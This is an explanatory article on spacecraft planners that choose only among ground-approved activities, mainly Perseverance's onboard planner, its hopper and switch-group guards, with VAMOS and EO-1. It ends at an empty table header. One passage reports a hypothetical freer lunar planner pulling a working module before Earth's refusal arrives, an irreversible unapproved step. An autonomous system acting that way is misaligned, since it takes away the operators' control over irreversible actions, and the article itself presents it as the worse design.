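# Spacecraft planners that choose only among options approved on the ground

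## What it means to approve the options and leave the choice on board

An onboard planner is software on a spacecraft that decides which activities run and when. An activity is a unit of work, such as taking a mosaic of images or driving to a new spot, and command sequences written on the ground carry it out. On a few missions the planner may choose only among approved options, which are activities, timelines or observation requests that people on Earth have already checked and sent up. It can delay an option, drop it or prefer another, but it cannot add one of its own.

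Most of the evidence comes from three systems. NASA's Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner on Mars since October 2023. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) designed the VAMOS experiment to let a fire-watching satellite add ready-made blocks of commands to its timeline. Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite, flew for more than twelve years with a planner that turned approved image requests into detailed operations. All three raise the questions of how much a spacecraft can still adapt once people have fixed its options, and how much work it takes to prepare those options. Before writing any alternatives, a designer has to decide what to leave to the spacecraft. The designer then has to protect later work from early choices, decide how many alternatives are enough, check them and judge the result. The sections below roughly follow that order.

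### The planning and uplink cycle

Mars is about 225 million kilometers from Earth on average, so a radio signal takes twelve and a half minutes to travel between them, which rules out steering a rover by joystick (*Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Satellites in low orbit are close by, but they pass over their ground stations only occasionally. So people usually write the plan ahead of time. In *Ground Assisted Onboard Planning Autonomy with VAMOS*, Wörle and Lenzen (2013) explain that a control center normally generates a fixed timeline of commands for a low-orbiting satellite, covering the period between the next uplink (the sending of commands from Earth) and a later one.

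On Mars the routine is more hurried, because each plan depends on what the rover found the day before. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017) studied this routine in three campaigns of the Curiosity rover, Perseverance's predecessor, in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*. The rover's team studies the latest data, picks activities, writes and validates the command sequences, and sends them up at the start of the sol, a Martian day about 40 minutes longer than Earth's. After that the rover works alone. It sends data back through orbiters at several points in the sol, but the team can use only the data that reaches Earth before the next planning shift to make the next plan.

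A Martian sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, and the team works in the Earth daytime, so its shifts drift out of step with the rover's sols. For weeks at a time, the evening data arrives too late to use in planning the following sol. Gaines and colleagues put these "restricted" sols at 41 percent of the mission. On a restricted sol, the rover follows a plan that the team wrote without seeing the previous sol's results. The team avoids large changes, especially driving, that would force it to plan the next sol for a place it has not yet seen.

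### Margin, and where it goes

People who plan this far ahead have to guess how long each activity will take. A drive may take longer on some terrain, and imaging time depends on the lighting. The Curiosity team therefore groups activities into blocks, and a master sequence starts each block at a set time. Every block includes some margin, which is extra time in case an activity runs over. If an activity runs past the margin, a cleanup step cuts it off so the next block can start. Planners keep energy and memory in reserve in the same way.

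Most activities finish early. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on a rover that has to heat its motors, drive and then make observations. Suppose, for illustration, that the plan allows an hour for heating from 10:00 and two hours for the drive from 11:00, with observations starting at 13:00, but heating takes only 40 minutes and the drive takes 90. Under a fixed sequence, the rover waits from 10:40 to 11:00, drives until 12:30, and waits again until 13:00. If an onboard planner is allowed to move start times, the drive runs from 10:40 to 12:10, and the observations can start 50 minutes early. If there is nothing useful to do, the rover can sleep instead. This matters because Perseverance uses more power just being awake than its power source supplies, as Reich and Chien (2025) point out in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, so waiting awake drains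 the battery.

Moving the start times can also reduce the margin a plan needs. In a fixed sequence, each activity has its own margin, and later activities can't use what is left over. Reich and Chien describe Perseverance's planner as drawing on shared margin. Suppose four activities each need 20 minutes of margin, or 80 minutes in total. If their overruns are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a shared pool of 40 minutes gives the same confidence about the total, because random errors partly cancel and the pool grows with the square root of the number of activities. The real saving is smaller because overruns aren't fully independent. For example, one cold morning slows every heater at once.

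Satellites waste margin too, though less of it is time and more is memory or energy. Wörle and Lenzen give the example of image files, whose compressed size depends on what is in the picture. An aging battery may store less of the solar panels' output than expected. Ground planners have to assume the worst case, so they leave out images that would have fitted. They learn of the leftover memory or energy only from telemetry at a later contact.

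*The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) compared Curiosity's predicted state of charge (how full the battery is, as a percentage) with the actual value over 19 sols and found differences of up to 20 percentage points. On sol 1170, the team dropped a sample-handling step and cut back weather measurements because the predicted charge was too low. The paper estimated that over the same 19 sols the rover had enough spare energy and idle waking time for another 72 hours of work toward the campaign's goals, and that two other campaigns, of 24 sols each, could have taken 62 and 69 more hours.

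Margin does not account for all of those hours. Plans that covered two sols used 12 percent less computer time per sol than single-sol plans, which Gaines and colleagues attribute to the limited time the team had to write and validate commands. An onboard planner can use the half hour left over when a drive finishes early, but only if someone on Earth had time to prepare an activity for it.

### Three ways to divide the work

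In the oldest arrangement, people on the ground decide everything, including the order and start times of activities, and the spacecraft executes a fixed sequence. The sequence may contain simple protections, such as the cleanup step.

At the other end, people send a broad goal and the planner creates its own activities. A rover told to explore an area would work out which points to visit, what to map at each and when to send the map home. An early example of goal-driven planning was NASA's Remote Agent experiment, which ran for 48 hours on the Deep Space One probe in 1999.

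When a spacecraft chooses among approved options, people on the ground write and check the options, and the spacecraft makes some of the remaining decisions based on conditions that nobody on the ground could know in advance. Those decisions may be small, such as whether to start a drive now or in ten minutes, or fairly large, such as whether to skip one observation and run another.

The official levels of autonomy do not quite capture this middle case. ECSS (2025), the European body that sets standards for space projects, divides the execution of normal operations into four levels: real-time control from the ground, pre-planned operations, adaptive operations and goal-oriented operations. Adaptive operations include responses to events and procedures stored on board, while goal-oriented operations involve replanning. Perseverance's planner rebuilds its schedule many times a sol, which looks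 like the goal-oriented level, yet every activity in that schedule came from Earth. The four levels grade how much the spacecraft does for itself but don't cover who checked the activities, which matters just as much for a restricted planner.

The line between approved options and goals is also not sharp. In VAMOS, one component responds to a detected fire by filling in a command template with the time and viewing angle for a new image. People approved the template but have never seen the finished commands. An observation request on Earth Observing-1 leaves even more detail to the software.

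### What "approved" can cover

Designs differ mostly in what "approve" means. At a minimum, people approve the content of each activity by confirming that its commands, in the given order, will not damage the instrument. This is the easiest thing to check, since an activity can stay the same whenever it runs. But it doesn't rule out conflicts between activities. Two that are harmless on their own may together drain the battery or need the same camera mast.

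People can close the gap by approving combinations, meaning the sets and orders in which activities may run. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten optional activities already give 1,024 different sets, before counting order or start times. Designers reduce the number by stating which activities must not overlap and which must follow others, or by packing several activities into one block and checking the block. VAMOS partly takes the second approach. Its ground system assembles consistent blocks and calculates, for each, how full the memory or how low the battery may be before the satellite has to leave the block out.

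People can also approve the rule the planner uses to choose. They accept that they will not see every outcome, and they check that the rule is sound. This is far easier when the rule is simple. Gaines explains that Perseverance's planner takes activities in a set order, finds a good place in the schedule for each, and never revises an earlier placement. This method misses some good schedules, so a tool on the ground searches for a favorable order beforehand.

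Approval of the final schedule is the strictest kind, and it leaves the spacecraft nothing to choose, even when software does the scheduling. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling* (2026) describes an example from NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory, where a program trained by trial and reward arranges blocks of images into a long schedule. Operators first certify that each block respects the instrument's limits, then separately check the whole sequence against the spacecraft's power and heat limits. This split makes the daily check much simpler, but a person still approves the schedule before it takes effect, so the spacecraft receives a fixed sequence.

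Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mission Systems Engineering*, recall that Perseverance's operators originally meant to simulate every way a sol might unfold and deal with the bad ones before sending the plan. The team gradually came to simulate only the most likely course, approve the plan on that basis and react to real problems as they arose. It can do this because it keeps the alternatives similar, and never sends a plan under which the rover might either drive or drill. The operators approve a set of activities, some constraints on them and a rule that they understand, plus one sample schedule that will probably turn out about right.

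The phrase "approved options" can mean different things, depending on what people checked before the onboard planner chose among them. On Earth Observing-1, people approved requests and relied on the planner for the detailed steps, so the mission depended much more on its software and models than VAMOS does.

### The case for the restriction and the case against it

Operators have good reasons to approve a planner's options on the ground. Wörle and Lenzen, who were trying to get a planner onto a satellite, concede that mission teams often regard onboard autonomy as an added risk and mostly prefer behavior they can predict in full. Onboard computers are also weak. Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 megahertz and handles some 90 software tasks; Reich and Chien estimate that a modern phone has fifty times the computing power. A planner that only has to place ready-made activities, or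 compare a reading with a threshold, can finish on such a machine without taking processor time from the tasks that keep the rover working. Faults are also easier to fix on the ground. An engineer in a control center can spot a faulty planning program and fix it the same afternoon, whereas a fault in orbit may go unnoticed until the next contact and persist until the one after. ECSS requires that the ground be able to switch off each autonomous function individually, but the command to do so also has to wait for a contact.

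The disadvantage is that the spacecraft can't do anything that nobody prepared. Leftover energy stays unused if no approved activity fits, a loss that Moffi and colleagues accept because they aimed only at the largest inefficiencies. Missed events are a more serious problem. A satellite that photographs a fire, or finds its target under cloud, ought to look again soon. If the decision has to come from Earth, the reaction takes at least the next two ground contacts, as Lenzen, Wörle and colleagues (2014) note in *Onboard Planning and Scheduling Autonomy within the Scope of the FireBird Mission*, and by then the fire has moved. Approved options help only with the kinds of event that somebody foresaw. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes an unforeseen failure in which a power unit at an uncrewed lunar outpost trips and the recorded spare is unserviceable. A system limited to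 pre-validated procedures resets the unit three times and then waits for Earth, although there is a working replacement in another unit nearby. A freer planner does worse in one respect, because it acts on unverified assumptions and pulls the working module out of a live unit before Earth replies with a refusal. It cannot undo that step. The paper's own system continues with reversible steps while it waits and holds the irreversible one until approval arrives. This is a strong argument against approving every step in advance, and a fairly strong one for keeping people in charge of irreversible steps.

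## Handing over timing, order and optional activities on Perseverance

People still write every sequence that moves Perseverance's wheels, arm and instruments. In October 2023 the onboard planner took over setting the start times of most of those sequences, along with waking the rover, heating its motors and shutting it down again. Later the team also let it reorder some activities and run extra ones when the rover had time and energy to spare. NASA calls the whole system, including the ground tools, Simple Planner.

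### What the team sends

Instead of sequences with fixed times, Perseverance's team sends a plan file, as Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, and the onboard planner works out a schedule from it. Rabideau and Benowitz (2017), who built an early prototype, set out the contents of the file in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*. For each activity it gives:

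- an expected duration;
- one or more windows in which the activity may start, each with a cutoff time at which the rover aborts it;
- the power it draws and the data it produces;
- the parts of the rover that must be warm before it begins;
- the activities it must not overlap, as when a drive would clash with an arm movement;
- the activities that must finish before it, and whether they must have succeeded;
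- a priority.

The file also sets limits for the whole plan. The battery must stay above a minimum state of charge throughout, and it must reach a separate level at handover, when the next plan takes over. The handover limit stops one plan from using energy the next one needs.

An activity's priority is its place in the queue, which isn't quite the same as its importance. If a close-up image can be taken only after the arm has moved, the arm movement has to come earlier in the queue, even if it matters only because the image needs it. Mandatory activities all come ahead of optional ones, so the optional ones can use only the resources left over. The team has to make sure before uplink that the mandatory activities fit under normal conditions. In the prototype, a mandatory activity could run past its expected duration and use some of the charge reserved for handover, while the rover would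 cut off an optional activity that ran long.

How much freedom the planner has depends mostly on the start windows. A science team that needs a picture at noon can ask for a narrow window around noon, which leaves the planner almost nothing to decide. Windows can also shrink by accident. The planner often schedules several sequences as one unit, so the ground software must give them a single window. At first it kept only the times that suited every sequence. If one sequence could start between 10:00 and 13:00 and another between 12:00 and 15:00, the unit could start only between 12:00 and 13:00. Hazelrig and colleagues call that rule draconian. The science teams were happy with looser windows that should suit them 99 percent of the time.

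A narrow window is risky on a cold day because heating takes longer and may delay an activity until its window has closed. When a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of leeway, a ground tool adds a helper activity that wakes and warms the rover 20 minutes earlier. But the helper uses more computer time, keeps the hardware warm for 20 more minutes, and may start the preheat in colder air (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

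The planner creates some activities itself, but only to support those in the file, by heating hardware or keeping the rover awake. In *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, Gaines (2025) counts more than 22,000 activities in a little over a year, of which the team requested more than 7,000. The rest are presumably mostly heating and waking, about two supporting activities for each requested one. People on Earth approve the temperature tables and battery limits from which the planner derives these activities, rather than each activity individually.

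The planner can't move a communication window, and its requests to sleep or wake go through the same checks as commands from Earth.

### Building a schedule

A scheduling run starts from the rover's current condition, including its battery charge and the activities it has already finished. In Gaines's 2022 flow chart, the planner first enters the communication windows and any activities about to start. It then takes the other activities in priority order and tries to fit each into the schedule.

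Suppose a 30-minute mosaic may start at any time from 11:00 to 15:00. It must not overlap a radio pass from 12:00 to 12:20, so it can't start between 11:30 and 12:20. It also depends on an activity that ends at 11:45, which leaves only start times from 12:20 to 15:00. The planner looks up how long the camera mast needs to warm up at that time of day and adds the heating. If the rover would otherwise be asleep, the planner adds a waking period or extends a nearby one, and checks that the battery will stay within its limits. If everything fits at 12:20, the planner schedules the mosaic then and updates its forecasts of power and charge before taking the next activity. If no time works, it leaves the mosaic out of this schedule.

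The planner never revises an earlier placement, so it can drop activities that would have fit. Rabideau and Benowitz give a simple example in which activity A can run at any time, activity B must start at a fixed time, and the two can't overlap. If A comes first in the queue, the planner may put it in the only slot B could use and then have to drop B, even though both would fit if A ran after B. Putting B ahead of A in the queue fixes this. A ground program called Copilot helps find a good order by simulating how a plan will run, using the same core algorithm as the rover. A dropped activity may still be scheduled later, because the next scheduling run can place everything that hasn't started yet from scratch.

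The planner works this way to save computing time. In the worst case, the prototype's running time grew in proportion to T × N³, where N is the number of activities and T is the number of forecasts the planner must check, such as battery charge and peak power. Its designers expected something closer to T × N² on average. Doubling the number of activities would therefore make a run four to eight times longer, even if the planner never reconsiders earlier placements.

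Gaines says heating is by far the most complicated part. A motor takes longer to warm up in the cold morning than in the afternoon, so the energy an activity needs depends on when it starts. The planner simplifies this by dividing the day into intervals of, for example, 15 minutes and treating the temperature as constant within each. Activities that use the same hardware can share a preheat if they run close together. The rover then only has to keep the hardware warm between them, so moving one activity can change how much energy another needs.

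Hazelrig and colleagues taught operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, the planner will start an activity as early as its window allows, even if waiting would save energy. The planner does not search for the time that uses the least energy. They then built a ground tool that looks for better times within the windows operators have set and passes on the result in a form the planner can use.

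### Adjusting the schedule without rebuilding it

In early designs, the planner built a new schedule every six minutes. Agrawal, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Rescheduling and Flexible Execution Methods*, recall that it was expected to run for up to three and a half of those six minutes. To leave enough processor time for other software, it would have had to run at very low priority, which would have made it slow to react.

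The version on Mars reschedules mainly when a plan begins, the rover wakes, an activity fails or the rover aborts it, or an activity ends well before or after its scheduled time. A timer also triggers a run about once an hour while the rover is awake, and a throttle prevents runs from following each other too closely. Reich and Chien report between 5 and 55 runs per sol, with an average of about 16. A run takes six seconds on average, so scheduling uses about a minute and a half of a typical sol. This is short enough for the scheduler to take precedence over the pathfinding software during a drive.

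Smaller deviations don't need a new schedule. A separate program checks the current schedule about once a second and can shift start times. *Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and colleagues, 2018) had defined this method, called flexible execution. If the rover is idle and the next activity is allowed to start, the program pulls it forward. If an earlier activity is still running, the program pushes the next one back. If an activity has waited too long, the program vetoes it, which triggers a full scheduling run.

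A drive might be scheduled for 11:00, with a window that opens at 10:30. If the preceding activity ends at 10:50 and the motors are warm, the drive can start immediately. If that activity runs until 11:05, the drive starts five minutes late. Flexible execution doesn't add activities to the schedule, so using the ten minutes saved in the first case for a new activity requires another scheduling run.

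Activities also come due while the planner is still computing a new schedule, so the old one still applies for a short period at the start of each run, called the commit window. JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, tried predicting each run's length with a model so that the window could be shorter when there was less to compute. The team decided the gain didn't justify more complicated flight software and kept the window fixed. When a run finishes early, flexible execution can recover some of the unused time anyway.

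If several activities run long, they can delay a drive past its last permitted start, a problem that fixed sequences avoid. Operators who share margin between activities may therefore need to give the earlier ones a cutoff, so that the rover ends them in time for the drive. To set these cutoffs, operators must again estimate how long activities take, though for fewer activities than before.

### The hopper

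Optional activities slow scheduling even if they never run, because the planner has to look for a place for each one. Gaines describes avoiding this slowdown by having the planner consider only a limited number of activities at a time. Further optional activities stay in a list called the hopper, and when an activity under consideration finishes, one from the hopper can take its place.

With a limit of 20, for example, the planner might consider 14 mandatory activities and 6 optional ones while another 10 wait in the hopper. After three activities have run, three of the ten move up. The limit has to be high enough to include every mandatory activity, because the planner can't reserve energy for something it isn't considering. A gap at 11:00 might go unused because the only optional activity that fits it is still in the hopper, so the team has to think about the order of the hopper as well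 as its contents.

Hazelrig and colleagues ranked the planner's capabilities by usefulness, counting time and energy saved as well as science gained. Automatic waking and shutdown came first and automatic heating second, both housekeeping decisions that scientists would not want to make. The hopper ranked fifth, changing the order of activities sixth and optional activities seventh.

### Two releases and 54 spare minutes

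Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, compares the first release to an accordion. Activities could take more or less time than planned and start earlier or later, but they stayed in order. When they finished early, the rover could sleep and save energy for later sols. To use more of the savings on the same sol, the second release could change the order within limits set by the team, lengthen drives and add optional activities. Once operators trusted the first release, relaxing its rules became the team's main goal for the planner, apart from fixing serious bugs. By May 2024, the ground system had all the capabilities the team wanted.

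In an illustrative case, three activities planned to take 60 minutes each are due to start at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00. Each ends 30 percent early, after 42 minutes, which frees 18 minutes each time and 54 in total. The example leaves out the time needed for heating and for starting up the computer, and assumes that the windows allow earlier starts.

| Arrangement | What runs | Where the 54 minutes go |
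|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 10:00–10:42, 11:00–11:42, 12:00–12:42 | Three waits of 18 minutes, with the rover awake |
| First release | 10:00–10:42, 10:42–11:24, 11:24–12:06 | Sleep until 13:00, which recharges the battery |
| Second release with a 40-minute optional observation | The same three, then the observation at 12:06–12:46 | 40 minutes of observing and 14 of sleep |
| Second release with an open-ended drive as the third activity | 10:00–10:42, 10:42–11:24, drive at 11:24–13:00 | 54 more minutes of driving, if the battery allows |

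Reordering saves time when an activity has to wait for its window to open. Suppose the second activity can't start before 11:00. The first release has to wait from 10:42 to 11:00 and finishes all three activities at 12:24. If the third activity doesn't depend on the second, the second release can start the third at 10:42 and finish all three at 12:06.

Thirty percent is close to the figures reported from Mars. Agrawal and colleagues cite an average of 28 percent from a study of Curiosity's campaigns. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of more than 20 percent for the same mission and explains why planners allow so much extra time. Under a fixed sequence, an activity that runs long can cancel the next one and everything that depends on it, so planners choose durations that keep such cancellations to fewer than one plan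 in a hundred.

The designers had intended a type of activity whose duration the onboard planner could extend, but the mission never enabled it. Waldram attributes the longer drives to starting early and driving until a set time of day. The planner chooses the start time, and the drive's own command sequence ends the drive. The ground team also limits a drive's planned length because the battery must not fall below 40 percent, but the battery usually has more charge on the day than the ground model predicted. The team can therefore allow a longer drive and let the command sequence end it if the charge falls too low.

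### What the planner has gained

By 29 January 2025, the planner had run 257 plans covering 429 sols, with 6,917 scheduling cycles. It had executed 7,810 activities that the team had requested, while the rover drove 13 kilometers and collected four rock cores. By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the totals were 384 plans, 656 sols, 10,688 cycles and 11,864 activities, with 17.4 kilometers driven and eight cores collected.

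These totals show that the mission relies on the planner, but they are weak evidence of its benefits, since a rover with fixed sequences would also have driven and taken pictures. The number of requested activities didn't grow, staying at about 18 per sol in both periods. The mission may still have benefited, because activities differ greatly in length and value.

In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols from sol 1319 onward, Chien found that 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the activities the team had commanded directly. At 18 activities per sol, this is a little over one extra activity per sol. A short weather observation counts the same as a long mosaic in this analysis, so the amount of science may not have increased by the same percentage.

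Because 96 percent of the optional activities fit, the planner seldom has to reject one. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the ground team leaves optional activities out of its power forecast, and that they tend to run even when the forecast shows no energy for them. Much of the benefit therefore comes from letting the team add work that a pessimistic forecast would have excluded. This is safe because the planner drops the activity on the rare sol when the forecast is right. The rover would probably have done more work with a longer list of optional activities.

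According to Gaines, starting drives early added nearly 800 meters in a little over a year, typically tens of meters per drive and as much as 75 in one. That is about 6 percent of the 13 kilometers driven by January 2025. The figure depends on an estimate of how far the rover would have gone under the old system. Gaines does not explain how that estimate was made, so the figure is less certain than a measured distance.

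The clearest energy saving came on sols 942 and 947, when the rover tried and failed to collect a rock sample. Moffi and colleagues report that the planner shut the rover down after each failed attempt, saving about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. The team could then try again on the next sol instead of using it to recharge. Some people on the project had said that sampling would always be too complex and risky for the planner. The savings on these two sols aren't typical, because a failed sampling attempt leaves an unusually large gap in the day.

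Before the planner flew, mission planners estimated that it would shorten the prime mission by about 70 sols, or 7 percent of its roughly 1,000 sols (one and a half Martian years). Nobody has published a measurement to compare with this estimate. Moffi and colleagues claim consistent energy savings, and Waldram calls the rover "significantly more efficient", but neither gives an average in watt-hours or minutes per sol. Chien thinks the most valuable gain is that the rover needs fewer recharge sols and so finishes a science campaign faster. The results from sols 942 and 947 make that plausible, but he doesn't say how many recharge sols the mission has avoided.

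The claims that the onboard planner improves science are supported by explanations of how it could do so and by individual cases. The rover recorded one optional movie of dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, works best within a narrow range of temperatures, and the old routine often warmed it too much because planners had allowed for colder conditions. The onboard planner can start heating later on a warm day and begin the observation as soon as the instrument is ready. Gaines and Chien both say this improves the measurements, but neither gives figures. Waldram adds that SHERLOC tolerates flexible heating poorly, so the team had to make special arrangements for it. The improvement therefore depends on how the team sets up each observation.

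The planner was also scheduling the rover's activities on sol 1215, when the rover took a core from a rock called Cheyava Falls that may preserve signs of ancient microbial life. This is good evidence that the team trusts the planner with important work, but it isn't evidence that a fixed sequence would have missed the sample.

### Saved energy can still go to waste

The first release mostly used spare time to let the rover sleep, which left more charge in the battery. But as the battery nears its limit, the planner keeps the computer awake to use up the surplus, and the saved energy is lost. Waldram attributes much of the difficulty to the ground model, which underestimates battery charge. The team therefore plans too little work, the rover saves still more energy by finishing early, and the battery reaches its limit before anyone can use the savings.

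The team can respond by offering more optional activities, letting the battery run lower so that it has room to recharge, or improving its forecasts. Forecasts are hard to improve because the mission still hasn't reconciled its three different power models, according to Hazelrig and colleagues. Optional activities are the most direct response because they use the energy on the same sol. They also need the most preparation, since someone has to write and check each one without knowing whether the rover will need it.

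Some of the planner's abilities will stay unused on this mission. Besides expanding activities, Waldram lists preferred start times, limits on data volume, complicated dependencies, pausing an activity for a radio pass, and switch groups, which would have let the rover choose between larger and smaller versions of the same activity. The team judged that the benefit of each to operations didn't justify the work of testing it and building procedures around it.

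## Offering larger and smaller versions of one activity

Optional activities use spare time and energy by adding work to the plan. The designers of Perseverance's planner also wanted the rover to be able to enlarge activities already in the plan. Operators would write several versions of one activity, differing only in how much time, energy and memory they use, and the onboard planner would run the largest version that fit within what was available. The designers called such a set a switch group. Exactly one version must run, so a switch group, unlike an optional activity, is mandatory.

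*Enabling Limited Resource-Bounded Disjunction in Scheduling* (Agrawal, Chi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a mosaic that can be one, two or four rows of four images, lasting 100, 200 or 400 seconds. Scientists would prefer the largest but would accept the smallest. With a switch group, the choice can wait until the rover has done most of the morning's work and its battery charge has been measured, so the team doesn't have to pick a size from cautious forecasts before the sol begins.

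### Why the scheduler can't simply try the largest first

Perseverance's scheduler places activities one at a time and never revises a placement, so it checks whether a mosaic fits only against the activities already in the schedule. This is a problem for the obvious method, which is to try the 400-second mosaic first, then the 200-second one if that doesn't fit, and then the smallest.

Suppose the mosaic can start at 12:00, and a mandatory observation that needs the same camera mast must start by 12:05. The mosaic is earlier in the queue. The time after noon is still empty when the scheduler reaches it, so the scheduler places the largest version, which ends at 12:06:40. The observation then has no permitted start time, and the scheduler leaves it out. The 200-second mosaic would have ended at 12:03:20, leaving room for both.

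Battery use can cause the same problem, even if the two activities are hours apart. A large mosaic at noon may leave too little charge for a mandatory activity at 15:00, and the scheduler then rejects the later activity because the mosaic is already in the plan.

Optional activities avoid this problem because they come last in the queue. Agrawal and colleagues considered putting switch groups last too, but saw two difficulties. The scheduler leaves fewer gaps if it fills the sol roughly from morning to evening, and holding a mosaic back to the end would break that order. Other activities may also depend on the mosaic, and the scheduler would have to place them before it. A further risk is that one version has to run, and by the end of the queue there might not be room for even the smallest.

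Three remedies have been proposed. Two of them, the Fixed Point guard and the Sol Wide guard, are sets of limits that a ground program computes before uplink, so the rover's scheduler only has to compare a forecast with a limit. In the third, the rover runs the scheduler several times, with a different version of the activity each time, and needs no limits from the ground.

### A deadline for the larger versions

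Both guards protect time in the same way. The ground program builds a schedule that contains only the smallest version of the mosaic and gives every activity its predicted duration. It notes when the smallest mosaic ends, and requires any larger version to end by then as well:

latest start of a larger version = end of the smallest version − duration of the larger version

If the smallest mosaic is scheduled from 12:00:00 to 12:01:40, the 200-second version has to start by 11:58:20 and the 400-second version by 11:55:00. If the rover is scheduled to be busy until noon, the 200-second version fits only if earlier work ends at least 100 seconds early, and the 400-second version only if it ends at least 300 seconds early. Later activities lose no time, because the larger versions get their extra time only from earlier activities that finish early.

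If activities finish 10 percent early on average, and each can start as soon as the previous one ends, 50 minutes of planned work will free the five minutes required. At the 28 percent found on Curiosity, 18 minutes of work would be enough. But the requirement grows with the length of the activity. For an observation with versions lasting 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, the rover could choose the largest only if earlier work ended 90 minutes early. At 10 percent, that would take 15 hours of planned work, far more than the rover does in a sol. The guard therefore suits short activities, or versions that don't differ much in length.

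It is also stricter than necessary because it doesn't depend on what comes after the mosaic. Even if the rover has nothing scheduled until 13:00, the largest mosaic must end by 12:01:40.

Agrawal and colleagues tried to loosen the guard by having the ground program place the smallest mosaic as late as its window allowed. If the mosaic may start as late as 12:30, the smallest version ends at 12:31:40, so the largest can start as late as 12:25. They recognized that a mosaic placed late can take time from a mandatory activity with a narrow window, which an earlier mosaic would not have affected. The wider limits can also let through the mistake that the guard should prevent. In the example above, a 400-second mosaic starting at 12:00 now meets its deadline, and the observation that has to start by 12:05 is lost again.

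### Two ways to protect the battery

The guards protect energy in different ways, but each must satisfy both the minimum state of charge and the separate level required at handover.

The Fixed Point guard deals with the minimum by checking the charge at one moment, the planned end of the smallest mosaic. Suppose that moment is 12:01:40 and the ground schedule predicts a charge of 60 percent. The scheduler may use a larger mosaic only if its own forecast for that time is still at least 60 percent. That is possible if earlier activities have used less energy than the ground predicted.

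For handover, the ground program calculates how much energy the plan will have left over, beyond the required level, if the smallest mosaic runs. A larger version's extra energy use must not exceed this amount. (The inequality in the paper is printed the wrong way round, but the text makes the meaning clear.) If the smallest mosaic uses 10 watt-hours, the largest uses 40 and the plan has 35 left over, the largest passes, because it needs only 30 more. The scheduler then reduces the leftover amount to 5 watt-hours for any other switch group in the same plan.

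The Sol Wide guard instead accounts for the energy that the rest of the queue will need. The scheduler starts by assuming that the rover will sleep and recharge for the whole sol, and each activity it places lowers the predicted charge. The ground program records the prediction just after placing the smallest mosaic and again after placing everything. The difference is the energy needed by the mandatory activities later in the queue, which may run earlier in the day than the mosaic.

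If the two predictions are 70 and 55 percent, the remaining activities need 15 percentage points. With a handover minimum of 50 percent, the onboard prediction must therefore be at least 65 percent after the scheduler places a larger mosaic. The scheduler accepts the largest version if the prediction with it is 67 percent, but tries the middle version if the prediction is 63 percent.

The ground program ignores the battery's upper limit when it calculates this reserve, because otherwise the calculation would leave out any charge above the limit. The limit still applies on the rover.

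A plan can have enough charge at handover and still fall below the minimum in the middle of the sol. To reduce that risk, the ground program simulates the plan many times with the guard in place, varying how long each activity takes. If any simulation loses a mandatory activity after running a larger mosaic, the program raises the required charge by a fixed amount. Agrawal and colleagues suggest replacing this fixed step, which may raise the requirement more than necessary, with a binary search for the lowest safe value.

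Neither guard protects memory. The team expected time and energy to run out first and left data volume for later work.

### Running the scheduler again

The third remedy, Multiple Scheduler Invocation, imitates a search that is too demanding for the scheduler. For most of the sol, the scheduler plans with only the smallest mosaic. As the mosaic's start time approaches, the rover runs the scheduler again with the largest version in its place and checks whether the new schedule still contains every mandatory activity. If one is missing, the rover tries the middle version. If that fails too, it rebuilds the schedule with the smallest.

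This method tests the larger mosaic against the actual plan for the rest of the sol. If the rover has an idle hour after the mosaic, the larger version can run into that hour, which the time guard would prevent. The team on the ground doesn't have to compute any limits. The extra runs use processor time, and the rover has to finish them before the mosaic is due.

Agrawal and colleagues compared two ways of deciding when to begin the extra runs. One starts them a set time before the mosaic, 15 minutes in their tests. The other waits until the activity before the mosaic has ended. Waiting that long gives the scheduler the latest information about time and energy, but it may leave too little time to try the larger versions.

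If time runs short, the smallest mosaic enters the commit window before the extra runs are over, and the scheduler can no longer replace it. The rover can then accept the smallest mosaic and stop trying to schedule a larger one, or it can veto the smallest mosaic, which removes it from the current schedule, and keep trying. A veto risks losing a mandatory activity altogether, because a later run may find no room for any version.

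A larger mosaic can also cause problems after the scheduler has accepted it. If another activity ends early before the mosaic begins, the scheduler runs again and keeps the larger version without testing the others. The new schedule may differ from the one that passed the test, so later mandatory activities could be harder to place. The rover could avoid this by waiting to reschedule until the mosaic is committed, but then it couldn't use any time freed before then.

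Early designs allowed three and a half minutes per run, so trying three versions could have taken more than ten minutes. At the planner's average speed on Mars, it would take about 18 seconds, though Gaines notes that some schedules can take tens of seconds each. The rover could probably have begun much closer to the mosaic than the 2019 tests assumed.

### Testing the remedies on simulated sols

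Agrawal and colleagues tested the methods on eight "sol types", the mission's best descriptions before launch of a working day on Mars. Each sol type had 20 to 40 activities. The team made ten variants of each by adding one switch group, in which the larger versions lasted two and four times as long as the smallest. They simulated each of the 80 variants 20 times for every method at each starting charge, which gave 1,600 simulated sols per method at each charge.

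In each run, a program drew the actual duration of every activity from a bell curve centered on 90 percent of the predicted duration. Curiosity's activities had taken a smaller share of their predicted time, but the Perseverance team hoped to plan with less margin.

The scoring put mandatory activities far ahead of everything else. A method also earned half a point for running the middle version and a full point for the largest, but the study compared these scores only among methods that kept every mandatory activity. The upper bound came from a scheduler that was given every activity's true duration in advance and chose the largest version that left room for all the mandatory work.

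| Method | Mandatory activities lost | Success in running larger versions |
|---|---|---|
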